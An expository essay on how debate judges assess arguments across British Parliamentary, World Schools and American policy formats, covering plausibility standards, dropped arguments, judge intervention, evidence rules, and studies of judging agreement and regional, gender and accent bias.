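Plausibility is a much looser test, since a claim only has to look true. A judge applying it would reject the claim that free buses had bankrupted every town that tried them, but would accept an invented story about one town. The test can also count against a true claim that sounds unlikely, unless the speaker explains it.

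Debaters can use what they know in rebuttal. It works best when an opponent knows the subject, has time left and can show why the claim is wrong. But a rebuttal, like the claim it attacks, can earn credit without being true. If the Government Whip had invented a second town where free buses led to more routes, he would have earned credit for it under the same minimal standards.

Claims about the debate itself are the one kind a judge can check thoroughly. If a Whip says the other side never explained how it would pay for the buses, the judge can look in her notes.

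However, she has to keep her specialist knowledge out of the ranking, along with anything she could look up after the last speech. This also applies when she assesses robustness. She estimates how well the story about the town would have held up by considering what the opponents could have done with the arguments already in the debate. A judge who knew that the town kept its routes would have to make the same estimate as one who had never heard of the place.

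### The World Schools marks

World Schools debates have two teams of three speakers, and judges mark style separately. Under the World Schools Debating Championships' *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025), judges mark each main speech out of 100, with 40 for content, 40 for style and 20 for strategy. Strategy covers whether the speaker understood the issues, chose the right ones and organised the speech well.

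A World Schools speaker can therefore gain marks for delivery that would earn nothing in BP. The World Schools Debating Championships' *Judge Academy* training slides give the example of a speaker who picks the right issues but mostly attacks distorted versions of the other side's arguments. She also describes the issues movingly enough to make them seem more important. The slides rate her average to slightly above average overall. A judge might give her 26 for content, 30 for style and 15 for strategy, for a total of 71, compared with 70 for an average speech.

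The weights affect the result less than they seem to. Judges must keep each main speech between 60 and 80, so content and style can each vary by only eight marks and strategy by four. Each judge also picks the winner by asking which team won the more important issues, then makes the marks match. The team with the most judges' votes wins, whatever the total marks. The training also comes somewhat closer to BP by teaching that content, style and strategy do not convince the voter independently of each other. But the rules define content as the argument "divorced from the speaking style", and the slides describe it as what a speaker says "as if ChatGPT is judging".

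The other contrast is in how judges treat weak arguments that nobody attacks. The argumentation theorist José Ángel Gascón reports in *Competitive debates and argumentative virtues* that World Schools judges must treat a weak argument as weak whether or not the other team exposes it, and he counts this among his reasons for thinking that debating rewards good arguments. His reading matches the current rules, updated in August 2025, under which a weak argument "should be marked accordingly" even if the other team misses the weakness.

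The next clause bars judges from using their personal beliefs or specialised knowledge to find weaknesses, though Gascón mentions only the beliefs. So a World Schools judge would also accept the invented story about the town, but she could mark the speaker down for not explaining why free fares led to cuts. A BP judge would also give less credit to a thin explanation, so the two judges differ only in degree. The World Schools judge marks the quality of every argument, while the BP judge applies a low standard and leaves most of the criticism to the opponents.

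World Schools judges have a further problem with weak arguments. In its training slides, the World Schools Debating Championships forbids them to penalise a team for a rebuttal that only the judge thought of. Yet the marking guide in the same slides describes the arguments in a 70-mark speech as "easy to attack" and those in a speech worth 77 to 79 as "hard to attack". A judge can hardly tell which they are without imagining an attack, so she routinely estimates robustness, which BP judges should do only when a team had no chance to reply. Many objections can be described either as a gap in the speaker's own explanation, which the organisers would presumably want her to mark down, or as an outside rebuttal, which they would want her to ignore. For example, "You never said why the cuts followed from free fares" points to a gap and "the cuts may have had another cause" is a rebuttal, but they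 make nearly the same criticism.

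## Why policy debate judges decide on the arguments as made

Many policy debate judges treat an argument as true for the rest of the round if the other team had a chance to answer it and didn't, and some do so even when they know it is absurd. A British Parliamentary judge, by contrast, can set aside a claim that no newspaper reader would believe, even if the other teams don't challenge it. The policy judges are following a theory of what a debate decision is about, which debaters call a paradigm.

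### What a vote for the affirmative means

Suppose the affirmative team proposes that Congress pay for tutors in struggling secondary schools, and the judge votes for it. What she means by her vote depends on her paradigm. *Judging paradigms* (Cox, 1983), a master's thesis on college debate, described five kinds of judge that had developed since 1915.

The two oldest kinds are the critic judge and the issues judge. The critic judge decides which team was more skilful in oral argument, so she can vote for the affirmative without endorsing its tutoring plan. The issues judge decides which side better defended its position on the resolution. Woods, in *Changing the Game?*, an essay for a 2003 journal forum on debate as a game, describes an early stage of debating in which judges decided by the "stock issues", a fixed list of points that the affirmative had to establish: that a serious harm existed,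 that the present system would not remove it (inherency), that the plan would (solvency), and that the plan was an example of the resolution (topicality). If the negative showed that the states were already hiring enough tutors, the affirmative failed on inherency and lost, even if tutors do a lot of good.

The policymaker, whom Cox calls the systems analysis judge, compares the advantages and disadvantages of competing policies. She imagines that Congress has adopted the plan, an assumption debaters call fiat, and asks whether the country would be better off with it than under the present system or the negative's counterplan. The negative can now admit that pupils are failing and that tutors would help them, and still win by showing that the plan would cause something worse. A vote for the affirmative means that the plan is the best of the policies compared in the round.

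The hypothesis tester treats the resolution as a scientist treats a hypothesis and asks whether the debaters have proved it true or false. The negative can therefore make arguments that contradict each other, such as that tutoring doesn't work and that the states should pay for it instead of Congress. A policymaker would find it odd to choose between the plan and a negative position that contradicts itself. To a hypothesis tester, each argument is a separate reason to doubt that Congress should pay, and one good reason is enough. Woods reports that this approach encouraged negative teams to offer several counterplans and disadvantages at once, sometimes with contradictory views of the world.

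Hypothesis testing comes closest to judging truth, because the judge evaluates the resolution rather than the teams. But she has only the evidence that the four students brought. She can't run another experiment, as a scientist could, and she has to decide soon after the last speech. She can decide only whether the affirmative proved the resolution in that round, and she may decide the opposite in the next one.

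The tabula rasa judge (Latin for "blank slate") starts without a theory of how to decide the round and lets the teams argue about which one she should use. The affirmative might say that she should compare costs and benefits, and the negative that she should vote on topicality before anything else. In *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment*, a dissertation on college debate judging, Corbit (2017) distinguishes external paradigms, whose criteria come from outside the round, from internal paradigms, whose criteria develop during it. Stock issues, policymaking and hypothesis testing are external, and tabula rasa is internal. Even a tabula rasa judge needs a default for when the teams don't discuss how she should decide. Woods says that in debates about policies this is usually some kind of cost-benefit comparison.

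A sixth theory treats debate as a game. Rief and Schrader (2021), who contrast this with the rival view of debate as civic education, cite writing on it from as early as 1901. Alfred Snider, author of *The Code of the Debater*, turned the idea into a theory of judging in the early 1980s. His *Gamemaster* (2003) describes policymaking as a "decision rule" inside the game, comparable to its accounting system. A judge who compares the costs and benefits of tutoring is then keeping score by an agreed method. Snider believed that most American teams and judges had been using the gaming paradigm, whether they knew it or not.

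If debate is a game, a judge can vote for a position without believing it. Woods notes that judges often begin explaining a decision with words like "I don't really believe this". He worries about debaters who reject this separation between voting and believing. Some teams that attack their opponents' assumptions argue that the round won't lead Congress to do anything, so the judge should vote as herself for the position she believes in. Woods thinks this turns the ballot into a pledge of belief and casts the opposing team as wrongdoers, which makes it harder for students to try out ideas they don't hold.

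### The flow and the dropped argument

Policy judges take notes on a flow, which usually has a column for each speech and a row for each argument. The judge writes the negative's claim that tutors cost too much in one column, the affirmative's answer beside it, and then the negative's reply. At the end she can trace any argument from the speech that introduced it to the final response to it. If the space beside an argument is blank, the other team dropped it.

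Debaters try to create blanks by "spreading", which Corbit describes as making so many arguments, so quickly, that opponents can't answer them all within the time limit. He mentions debaters who train to speak at 450 words a minute, about three times the speed of ordinary conversation.

In the debate about tutors, the second negative speaker makes seven objections. In the sixth, which takes fifteen seconds, she argues that the plan will cause a nuclear war, because federal spending on tutors will widen the deficit, a wider deficit will weaken the dollar, allies will stop trusting America to protect them, and one of them will build a nuclear bomb and use it. Her partner then speaks on topicality. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's current high school rules, the first affirmative rebuttal speaker has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of negative argument. He responds on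 the cost and shortage of tutors, topicality and several other points, but overlooks the argument about nuclear war.

In the next speech, the negative abandons every argument except the one about war. The speaker says that the affirmative had a chance to answer it and didn't, so the judge must accept that the plan leads to war, which would kill the pupils the tutors are meant to help. The last affirmative speaker replies that American deficits have grown for years without any such war. It is a good answer, but his team should have given it one speech earlier, when the negative could still respond. The judge disregards it as new and votes negative.

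She first treated the dropped argument as true, then decided that it mattered more than anything the affirmative had won. If the affirmative had dropped an argument that tutors would need parking spaces, she would have treated that as true too, but it wouldn't have outweighed better schooling. *Debate Judge Prep Information*, from the American league NCFCA, tells judges of the league's value debates that they need not treat dropping a lesser argument as a losing move if a more important one outweighs it.

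Comparing costs and benefits makes extreme claims attractive even when opponents answer them. Suppose the affirmative had replied in time, and the judge thought there was one chance in a thousand that the plan would lead to a war that killed eight billion people. Multiplying the two gives eight million expected deaths, which no tutoring scheme can offset. Debaters distinguish "offence", a reason to vote for their side, from "defence", a reason to think the other side's argument is weaker than it looks. On this arithmetic, defence that leaves any risk isn't enough, so the affirmative would need to argue that its plan makes war less likely. A judge can avoid this result by treating a sufficiently unlikely chain of causes as no risk, but then she has to decide for herself how unlikely it must be.

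Debaters summarise the dispute in the slogan "tech over truth". DebateDrills' *Tech and Truth*, a post on a coaching company's blog, describes a pure "tech" judge as one who accepts every conceded argument, even an obviously false one, along with whatever the debater said would follow from it. Under the opposite approach, "truth over tech", a pure "truth" judge decides by her own view of which arguments are correct, and may ignore a conceded argument that she thinks is false. She may also apply a team's answer to one argument to a different argument, even if the team never made the connection. The post rejects both extremes.

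### The case for not intervening

Like BP teams, policy debaters don't choose their side, so a judge who voted for the policy she preferred would be unfair to one of them. Judges who know the subject well probably have more opinions about it, so a rule that covered only ignorant judges wouldn't help. James Fishback, who founded a rival debate league, has accused high school judges of letting ideology into their decisions, and FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, discussed the accusation on its podcast. If he is right about even some judges, the remedy seems to be for judges to intervene less.

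Non-intervention also makes results more predictable because, as in BP, debaters can't answer an objection that only the judge thought of. The ballot for Public Forum, an American format for a more general audience, gives this as a reason. According to an extract published by Chandler Unified School District, it reminds judges that debaters "can't read your mind" and so can only answer what their opponents argue.

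A third argument is that opponents, not the judge, have a duty to expose bad arguments. *"Debate" is not an activity* (Elasky, 2025), an essay by a former debater, contrasts debate with football, where a referee stops the match when a player breaks the rules. In debate, the teams can settle the matter by arguing about it. Elasky suggests that a team with no answer to a claim that seems wrong should improve or change its strategy, because the claim "might just be true".

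That is a good reason for debaters to take odd claims seriously when they have months to research them, but a weaker reason for a judge to believe one at the end of a round. The affirmative speaker dropped the war argument because he was answering six other objections in five minutes, which is no evidence that the argument is true. Judges can accept a dropped claim for scoring purposes without believing it. The case for the rule then depends less on whether dropped claims tend to be true than on whether students learn to answer them. A student who has lost to the war argument once will probably have an answer ready the next time.

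### The case for intervening

Bryce Piotrowski, who directs debating at an American school, argues against the rule that judges decide on the arguments as made in the National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*. He writes about Public Forum, but the practices he describes are also common in policy debate. He imagines a team that claims, without reading any evidence, that large data centres use so much water that they will destroy the environment and cause human extinction. The opponents never answer this claim but are ahead on everything else. He says a judge who votes for the opponents has already accepted that judges should sometimes intervene.

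Piotrowski then shortens the claim step by step until it is only "Data centers → extinction!" He expects every reasonable judge to decide at some point that the team hasn't made an argument, and judges disagree only about where that point is. Judges also reject new arguments in late speeches and punish teams for refusing to share evidence, often when no written rule requires them to. If intervention means applying the judge's own standards, all judges intervene.

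This shows that pure non-intervention is impossible, but it doesn't show that all intervention is alike. A judge who refuses to credit a sentence fragment applies a standard that both teams can meet, while one who refuses to credit an argument against tutoring because she used to be a tutor favours a side. Piotrowski accepts this distinction. He doesn't want judges to supply reasons for teams or imagine arguments that nobody made. He complains that supposedly neutral judges already do this when they read parts of the evidence that the debater skipped, join the fragments using their own knowledge of the topic, and credit the team with the result.

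His test is whether the judge can explain the argument back to the debaters, with a claim, a reason for it and a consequence, without adding reasoning of her own. If she can't, the argument was incomplete, the other team had nothing to answer, and she should ignore it. A team that supplies the missing reason in a late speech has made a new argument. Piotrowski gives an example from the 2026 Tournament of Champions, a leading American high school event, where a successful team's case for a Russian war in Europe included the phrase "Increased artillery 17-fold" without explaining why more shells would mean war.

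The negative's argument about tutors might well fail this test. The judge could repeat that a wider deficit weakens the dollar, but the speaker never explained why a weaker dollar would make allies doubt American protection. If the negative had added a sentence explaining each step, the argument would have been complete but still absurd. Piotrowski says his objection to the speech about Russia is not that its claims are false. His reform raises the standard of explanation, but a judge who follows it could still vote for a complete argument that she knows is wrong.

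The DebateDrills post goes further. It argues that judges should reject arguments that are missing a step, but shouldn't reject a step merely because it is poor. It also argues that they should reject blatantly false arguments. For example, a team might read "USFG", the usual abbreviation for the United States federal government, as the "United States Facetors Guild" and say that a guild can't carry out the plan. In response to the objection that nobody can draw a clean line between true and false arguments, the post argues that judges can recognise the blatant cases, and that losing a few doubtful but true arguments is acceptable if it removes the clearly false ones.

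Letting judges reject arguments as blatantly false is riskier when most judges in a region share the same politics, because an argument can look blatantly false to all of them if they have never heard anyone defend it well. The BP exception for claims that contradict common knowledge carries the same risk, but BP judges at least have to ask what a newspaper reader would think. Policy judges have no such listener to consider when they reject a claim as absurd.

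Both essays focus more on incentives than on any single verdict. Piotrowski writes that debaters will make sketchier arguments if judges reward them and better ones if judges reward those. Woods similarly argued that counterplans would never have caught on in policy debate if judges hadn't voted for them. Corbit describes the same process with speed. Judges at first criticized fast, jargon-filled speaking on their ballots, but later accepted and coached it. Dissatisfied coaches founded new associations to escape it, but their debaters soon adopted the same tactics. *Gaming as Control*, another essay on the theory, reports that debaters in the 1980s used the idea of debate as a game to defend speaking quickly. These are accounts by people who coached or debated, not measurements, but they agree that teams copy what wins.

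Even a judge who wants to avoid intervening may have to choose between arguments. In *The Tabula Rasa Myth*, Asafu-Adjaye (2021) describes a round he judged in Lincoln-Douglas, an American one-against-one format. In the final speeches, the negative relied entirely on topicality. The affirmative spent about twenty-five seconds defending its reading of the resolution and the rest of the speech arguing that the negative's argument was itself harmful. Asafu-Adjaye voted affirmative, and then faced a complaint that the affirmative had conceded topicality and so should have lost. He answered that the affirmative had compared the two issues at least a little, so voting for it was the least interventionist choice. He admits that another judge could have voted negative.

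He thinks judges intervene most often without realising it, by filling a gap in a speech with something they heard in an earlier round. The students then have to beat the best version of the argument that the judge remembers. He concludes that tabula rasa "is and will always be just a myth", but he advises judges to try to come closer to it by looking harder at the gaps when a familiar phrase makes them want to fill one in.

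### Specialist rounds and citizen judges

The rule about dropped arguments depends on a judge who can keep a full flow at high speed. Elasky calls debate before such judges "flow debate" and contrasts it with "lay debate", where the judges are mainly parents and volunteers. In a lay round, debaters speak at a normal pace and appeal to common sense. He says most county and state tournaments in the United States use lay debate, while flow debate dominates the prestigious national circuit, especially in policy debate and Lincoln-Douglas.

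The same resolution can lead to different debates before lay and flow judges. Elasky gives the example of a 2019 Lincoln-Douglas resolution that the United States ought not to provide military aid to authoritarian regimes. In a lay round, the students would debate military aid in general. In a flow round, the affirmative might defend only an end to arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the negative would need to have prepared for that plan and every other plausible one. Elasky estimates that a lay debater can get by with around fifty hours of research on a topic, while flow debaters may spend thousands of hours over their careers.

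He thinks laypeople are as unqualified to judge flow debate as they would be to judge Olympic gymnastics. The comparison fits the skill of following forty arguments at three hundred words a minute, but it fits the subject matter less well. Ordinary voters help decide whether Congress pays for tutors, and a team that can't make its case to them lacks something debate is supposed to teach. Corbit, who wants the educational aims restored, reports that by the mid-1970s people outside the activity could no longer follow college rounds.

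Judges in several American formats are still asked to think as ordinary citizens. *Judging Instructions for Public Forum Debate* requires debaters to persuade a "citizen judge", meaning a member of an American jury. The Reagan Foundation's judges take the standpoint of the average American voter, and the foundation warns debaters that heavy use of debate jargon may cost them marks.

Public Forum asks judges to take a citizen's standpoint but tells them not to intervene, and the two can conflict. Jurors decide on the evidence they hear in court, but they are free to disbelieve a witness whom nobody contradicted. A citizen judge who acted like a juror could disbelieve an unanswered claim that data centres will end the human race. The more experienced judges who now hear many Public Forum rounds often won't do that, which is Piotrowski's complaint.

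### What keeps falsehood in check

Policy judges rarely rule on whether a claim is true, but the rules limit what debaters can present as evidence. The National Speech & Debate Association's 2025–26 rulebook defines evidence as facts, statistics or examples that the debater attributes to a specific, identifiable, authoritative source. Debaters must give at least the author's surname and the year aloud when they introduce evidence. They must also have a full written citation ready, mark which words of a passage they read, and be able to show the original source, or a copy of the relevant pages, to an opponent who asks during the round. They can't shorten a quotation with their own ellipses or rely on a private letter from an expert. They may use generative AI to find articles but can't cite it as a source, and they must be able to produce the original of anything they quote or paraphrase.

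The association treats some breaches far more severely than others:

| Breach | What it means | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty citation or marking | Leaving out the author or year, or not showing which words the debater read | Left to the judge, from no action to deciding the round on it |
| Clipping | Claiming to have read the whole of a marked passage after skipping some of it | Loss of the round and zero speaker points |
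| Straw argument | Presenting a view that an author describes in order to refute as the author's own | Loss of the round and zero speaker points |
| Distortion | Adding or removing words so that the author's conclusion changes significantly, such as deleting "not" | Loss of the round and disqualification from the tournament |
| Non-existent evidence | Being unable or unwilling to produce the source, or citing one that doesn't contain the claim | Loss of the round and, unless the debater produces the source soon afterwards, disqualification |

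When a team formally accuses its opponents of distorting, clipping or inventing evidence, the debate stops, and the judge examines the evidence and decides at once. The accused team loses the round if the accusation is right, and the accusing team loses if it is wrong. A team that is less sure can instead argue that the evidence is unreliable, which the judge treats like any other argument.

The rules require debaters to report sources faithfully, but do much less to ensure that the sources are right. A student can quote an eccentric economist on how tutoring leads to war without breaking any rule, as long as the quotation is accurate. She can also make the claim without a source, as the negative speaker did, because the association treats unattributed ideas as the student's own opinion, not as evidence. But the rules do penalize the kind of invention that a BP panel can't detect. A BP speaker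 who makes up a town that cut its bus routes risks only a rebuttal, while a policy debater who attributes the same story to a named newspaper article risks disqualification if an opponent asks to see the article.

Disclosure gives opponents time to find mistakes. Elasky says that in flow debate, teams customarily post on a public website the positions and evidence they have already used, and the affirmative tells the negative before the round which plan it will defend. If a weak source wins a round in October, later opponents can look up its author and prepare an answer. Elasky says that competition tends to push debaters towards the truest arguments. That seems plausible for a plan that a team defends all season, since many opponents will have looked for its faults. It is less plausible for a fifteen-second claim that a team hopes its opponents will miss, because such a claim succeeds when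 opponents lack speaking time, not research. Disclosure is also not universal. At the association's National Tournament, a team may refuse without penalty to give its opponents a copy of its case or plan, though it has to share evidence on request.

Policy judges at the National Tournament must also disclose how they judge by submitting a written paradigm in advance, and every judge must give a written reason for the decision. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judge Paradigm Standards* (2025) suggests that judges describe their experience, how fast a speaker they can follow, how they take notes and which arguments have persuaded them before. A team that reads the paradigm can find out whether its judge will vote on an absurd argument that went unanswered, and so decide whether the argument is worth fifteen seconds. On the national circuit, teams also rank judges before a tournament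 and strike some, who then won't hear their debates. Elasky counts this as a protection against biased judges, but it also lets teams avoid an unbiased judge because she expects arguments to make sense.

The association doesn't want paradigms to contain absolute refusals. A judge shouldn't write that she hates theoretical arguments, but she can say that she finds arguments about real-world effects most persuasive. Piotrowski's test would probably be acceptable, since it applies to every type of argument. Judges also shouldn't publish specific biases about the topic, such as an intention to vote against tutors, and the association may edit or remove paradigms that break its standards. Elasky values paradigms partly because teams can read them and adapt to the judge, but teams can't adapt this way to a bias she isn't allowed to publish.

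## How far trained judges agree with each other and with ordinary listeners

Two panels of judges may rank the teams in the same debate differently. British Parliamentary judges claim to assess speeches as an ordinary intelligent voter would, so it also matters whether ordinary people would agree with their rankings. In 2014 Eric Barnes, who teaches philosophy and coaches debating at Hobart and William Smith Colleges (HWS) in New York State, looked for evidence on both kinds of agreement by having panels of novices and panels of expert judges watch the same debates.

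### Experts and novices in the same rooms

*Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* (Monash Debating Review, 2014) reports a study Barnes ran at the HWS Round Robin, an invitational tournament for sixteen of the world's strongest BP teams. Each team meets every other team exactly once over five rounds, for a total of twenty preliminary debates, and the top four go on to a final.

The sixteen expert judges were among the most accomplished in BP debating. Thirteen had judged knock-out rounds at Worlds, and the other three had comparable records elsewhere. Barnes also recruited forty novices, who were staff and academically strong students at the colleges with no experience of competitive speaking. They had about half an hour of instruction, watched the debates in panels of three, and then had fifteen minutes in another room to rank the four teams. Every judge, expert or novice, wrote down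 a private ranking before the discussion, so Barnes could compare individuals as well as panels.

The novices' instructions were close to the BP standard but not identical. Barnes asked them to set aside their own views, adopt the "bland beliefs of a typical, intelligent, educated person" and decide which team would persuade an unbiased audience of such people. He also told them to reject any claim that such a person would reject, even if no other team had refuted it. That gives a judge more freedom than the manual does, because a BP judge has to give some credit to a merely doubtful claim if nobody answers it.

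### Counting the disagreements

Barnes measured the divergence between two rankings by counting how many of the six pairs of teams they put in a different order. Suppose an expert panel ranks the teams Closing Opposition, Opening Opposition, Opening Government, Closing Government, and a novice panel ranks them Opening Government, Closing Opposition, Opening Opposition, Closing Government. The panels disagree on whether Opening Government beat Closing Opposition and whether it beat Opening Opposition, but agree on the other four pairs, so the divergence is 2. Identical rankings score 0 and exactly reversed rankings score 6.

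The expert and novice panels' final rankings were fairly close on this scale. The table's last column shows what two random rankings would produce, calculated from the 24 possible orders of four teams.

| Pairs of teams in a different order | Expert panel against novice panel | Two random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 44% | 17% |
| 2 | 28% | 21% |
| 3 or 4 | 28% | 46% |
| 5 or 6 | 0% | 17% |

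Novice panels differed from expert panels slightly less than individual experts on the same panel differed from each other. This doesn't show close agreement, because the experts disagreed a lot. For each panel of three, Barnes counted the pairs of teams that every two judges had privately ranked in a different order, and added up the three counts. The total can range from 0 to 12, because at least two of the three judges must agree on the order of any two teams. Expert panels averaged 5.9, novice panels 6.5 and random rankings 8.9. Divided by three, these totals mean that two experts who had just watched the same debate disagreed on average about roughly two of the six pairs of teams, compared with three for two people ranking at random.

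The three experts on a panel never gave identical private rankings in any of the twenty debates. In 47 per cent of expert panels the disagreement was small (a total of 2 or 4), but in 18 per cent it was 10 or 12, meaning that the judges' rankings had almost nothing in common before discussion. Among novice panels, 28 per cent had little or no disagreement, including two that agreed completely, and another 28 per cent had totals of 10 or 12. Barnes had expected training to make a bigger difference. The gap between 5.9 and 6.5 was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. This doesn't show that experts and novices are equally consistent, because with so few panels, and totals that varied by about three points from one panel to the next, the study could easily have missed a real gap of two points.

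Experts also moved further from their private rankings during the discussion, by an average of 1.8 pairs against 1.3 for novices, a significant difference. This is surprising because the novices started further apart. Perhaps the novices compromised while the experts persuaded each other to see the debate in a new way. Barnes also raises the possibility that the experts talked themselves out of accurate first impressions. Under the tournament's current rules, in the *Round Robin Vision Statement*, Hobart and William Smith Colleges ask panels to finish within fifteen minutes because they consider further discussion as likely to distort a decision as to improve it.

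### What the agreement is worth

Modest differences in single debates added up over the tournament. If the novices' rankings had counted, the first-placed team would have stayed first, and the second-placed team would have come fourth, reaching the final on a tie-breaker. The other two finalists would have finished eighth and ninth. The two sets of judges gave a team totals that differed by 2.6 points on average, and the average total was 7.5.

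We can't tell from this study whether novices would have sent the wrong teams to the final, because no room had two expert panels. A second set of experts might also have changed two finalists, especially in a field where the teams were so close in ability. Barnes could compare two panels of the same kind only in five rooms, which had enough volunteers for two separate novice panels. Their rankings differed by 0.8 pairs on average, compared with 1.4 between these panels and the experts. That may be a sign that novices share a way of listening that experts have lost, though Barnes rightly says that five rooms are too few to test it. The Round Robin now aims to have two expert panels in every debate, which would make it possible to measure how much experts differ from each other.

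The results give limited support to the claim that BP judges assess a debate as an ordinary person would. Expert judges agreed with a panel of educated outsiders about as closely as they agreed with one another. But the outsiders worked or studied at an American college and had just spent half an hour learning to ignore their own opinions. Like the judges, they were trying to imitate an ordinary intelligent voter. A random sample of voters, asked only which team had convinced them, might have ranked the teams quite differently.

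The study also can't show which panel was right, since there is no correct result to check a debate's ranking against. A novice panel and an expert panel that both put Closing Opposition first may have noticed the same good argument or believed the same invented example. Barnes also notes that twenty debates are a small sample, that an elite tournament may not resemble an ordinary one, and that he had to discard some incomplete forms. The teams competed under code names, but most of the experts probably recognised the debaters, while the novices knew nobody's reputation. Some of the difference may therefore reflect reputation rather than training.

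Block argued in *Not a judgement call* that laypeople can't apply rules as complicated as those of BP. That worry looks weaker after the study, because the novices produced similar rankings with hardly any rules.

### Position in the debate

Both groups tended to rank Closing Opposition high and Opening Government low, and the tendency was stronger among the novices. Barnes found the same pattern in seven earlier years of the Round Robin and at the 2014 Worlds in Chennai. Because people with no debating background also showed it, he concludes that it comes from how the positions relate to an audience rather than from habits judges pick up on the circuit.

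He uses "bias" only in the statistical sense, and the pattern needn't mean that judges were unfair. Closing Opposition has heard almost everything before it speaks and has the last word, so its speeches may simply be better. Or listeners may remember the end of a debate most clearly. Trained judges learn to ask how Opening Government's arguments would have stood up to the teams that spoke after it, which might explain why their preference was milder, though the numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

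The pattern is less regular elsewhere. Many tournaments publish the average points that each position earned on each motion. The figures in the table come from the *Motion Statistics* pages of ABP 2020, an Asian BP championship, and two 2024 tournaments, SNDO and Vaagyudh. If position made no difference, every figure would be close to 1.50.

| Tournament and subject of the motion | Debates | Opening Government | Opening Opposition | Closing Government | Closing Opposition |
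|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABP 2020, historical redress | 40 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| SNDO 2024, term limits for members of parliament | 28 | 1.25 | 2.07 | 1.54 | 1.14 |
| SNDO 2024, independent publishing | 27 | 1.52 | 1.93 | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| Vaagyudh 2024, queer media | 24 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.75 | 1.33 |

Closing Opposition did no better than average in any of these four rounds, and Opening Opposition did best in three of them. Some of this is luck, because chance alone typically moves a position's average over 28 debates by about 0.2 points either way. Opening Opposition's 2.07 on term limits is harder to attribute to luck, and the most likely explanation is that the motion gave that team the best material. Four rounds can't overturn the pattern that Barnes found over several tournaments, but they suggest that the motion can matter more than the speaking order. Tournament organisers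 know this, and the Tabbycat software includes a statistical test for unbalanced motions, which its *Standings Rules* describe.

The side a team argues also matters in American two-team debating. Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, examined rounds at the Tournament of Champions from 2004 to 2009. To separate bias from ability, they predicted that if team A beat B and B beat C, A should beat C. They found evidence that a team's side and region affected decisions, and suggest that these effects may explain the many results that contradicted their predictions.

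### A judge from home

Regional bias is probably the best documented problem with BP panels. Falkenstien, in *Rooting for the Home Team* (2013), studied the early knock-out rounds of Worlds in Manila and Berlin. Two of the four teams in each room go through, so a team with no advantage should advance about half the time. Falkenstien counted judges as experienced if the organisers had chosen and subsidised them for their record, rather than if they had come with a competing university. In Berlin, teams advanced 21 per cent of the time when the panel had no experienced judge from their own region, 52 per cent when it had one, and 60 per cent when it had two or more.

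Advancement rates differed most when a panel had at least two judges from one team's region and none from another's. Across both championships, the team with at least two judges from its region advanced 64 per cent of the time and the team with none advanced 20 per cent of the time. But when one team had two experienced judges from its region and the other had one, the two teams did equally well.

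Falkenstien thinks this last result is evidence against deliberate cheating, because two judges determined to help their own region could have outvoted the third. She suggests that judges find arguments in a familiar style slightly easier to believe. The panel will listen to a colleague who understands the unfamiliar team and can explain its case, but without one it stops considering that team early. In her view, much of the bias comes from what the panel fails to discuss, and adding one well-respected judge can remove most of it. Adding a less experienced judge only raised the unrepresented team's chances from 20 to 31 per cent.

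Falkenstien's figures are limited because judges were not assigned at random. If strong debating regions supply both more judges and better teams, their teams will advance more often even with impartial panels. She replies that low-ranked teams also did better with a judge from home, but that result was not statistically significant. She argues more convincingly that simple differences in talent wouldn't explain why the effect nearly vanished when each team had one judge from its region. In these rounds, 31 per cent of North American teams had no judge from their region, compared with 5 per cent of European teams.

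### Gender, language and accent

Gender is harder to study, because men and women may give different speeches and judges may also score the same speech differently depending on the speaker's gender. In *Men Outspeak Women* (2013), Pierson analysed 35,062 marks from thirteen years of the European championship and one Worlds. Men scored 1.2 points more per speech than women on average, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. Men had also attended more championships. Each extra year of experience was associated with about 1.8 more points, but experience accounted for only part of the gap.

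Pierson then looked for bias in the judges by comparing the marks each judge gave to men and women with the marks the same speakers got from other judges. After correcting for testing many judges, she found no individual with a significant bias. But the seventeen judges who marked at both championships in 2013 tended to favour the same gender each time, which they wouldn't do if gender had no effect on their marks. Some may have favoured women. She concludes that judges' bias is a plausible part of the explanation for the gap, but that the evidence for bias is much weaker than the evidence for the gap.

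Other studies also leave it uncertain whether judges are biased by gender. Henson and Dorasil found no sex bias at the Tournament of Champions. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* reports a gender gap in American high school debating but no evidence that female debaters do better before a female judge. Nguyen (2021), in *The (Great) Persuasion Divide*, studied 1,517 transcripts from leading university tournaments and found that women hedged more than men, spoke more personally and gave longer, vaguer answers to points of information. A judge who marks down a hedged claim may be applying the BP rule that precise reasons are stronger, or may be mistaking modesty for weakness. Pierson proposes having judges hear the same speech from speakers of different genders, which would help to separate these explanations.

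The evidence on accent comes mainly from debaters' own reports. *Language, cultural and religious discrimination in debating* (Buckley, 2013) surveyed 1,022 debaters from 35 countries. A third said they had personally suffered discrimination over race, religion, nationality or language, as did 40 per cent of those who spoke English as a second language. Half of all respondents agreed that judges tended to favour Western examples. Buckley recruited people through Facebook for a survey with "discrimination" in its title, so these percentages probably overstate how common the experience is, and they don't measure any effect on verdicts. She also reports that at the 2009 Australasian championships several judges said they "couldn't understand anything" her Indonesian teammate had said, although the teammate was studying on a scholarship at Monash University in Australia and teaching undergraduates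 there. If Buckley's account is right, those judges let the teammate's English count against arguments they could have followed.

### Votes before and after a debate

The novices at HWS had to imagine an unbiased listener. Organisers of public debates often ask ordinary people for their own opinions instead. At Intelligence Squared, a series of public debates in London and later New York, audience members vote for, against or undecided on the motion when they arrive and again at the end. In the American series the winner is the side whose share of the vote has grown more, so a side can win even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

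*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang et al., 2016) used audience votes and transcripts to compare the winning and losing sides in 108 American Intelligence Squared debates. In the open discussion, winning sides tended to pursue their opponents' points, while losing sides tended to keep promoting their own. BP judges reward the same behaviour, which they call engagement, so the audience and the manual seem to agree on this point. The finding is a correlation, though, and a side with a strong case may find it easier to take on its opponents.

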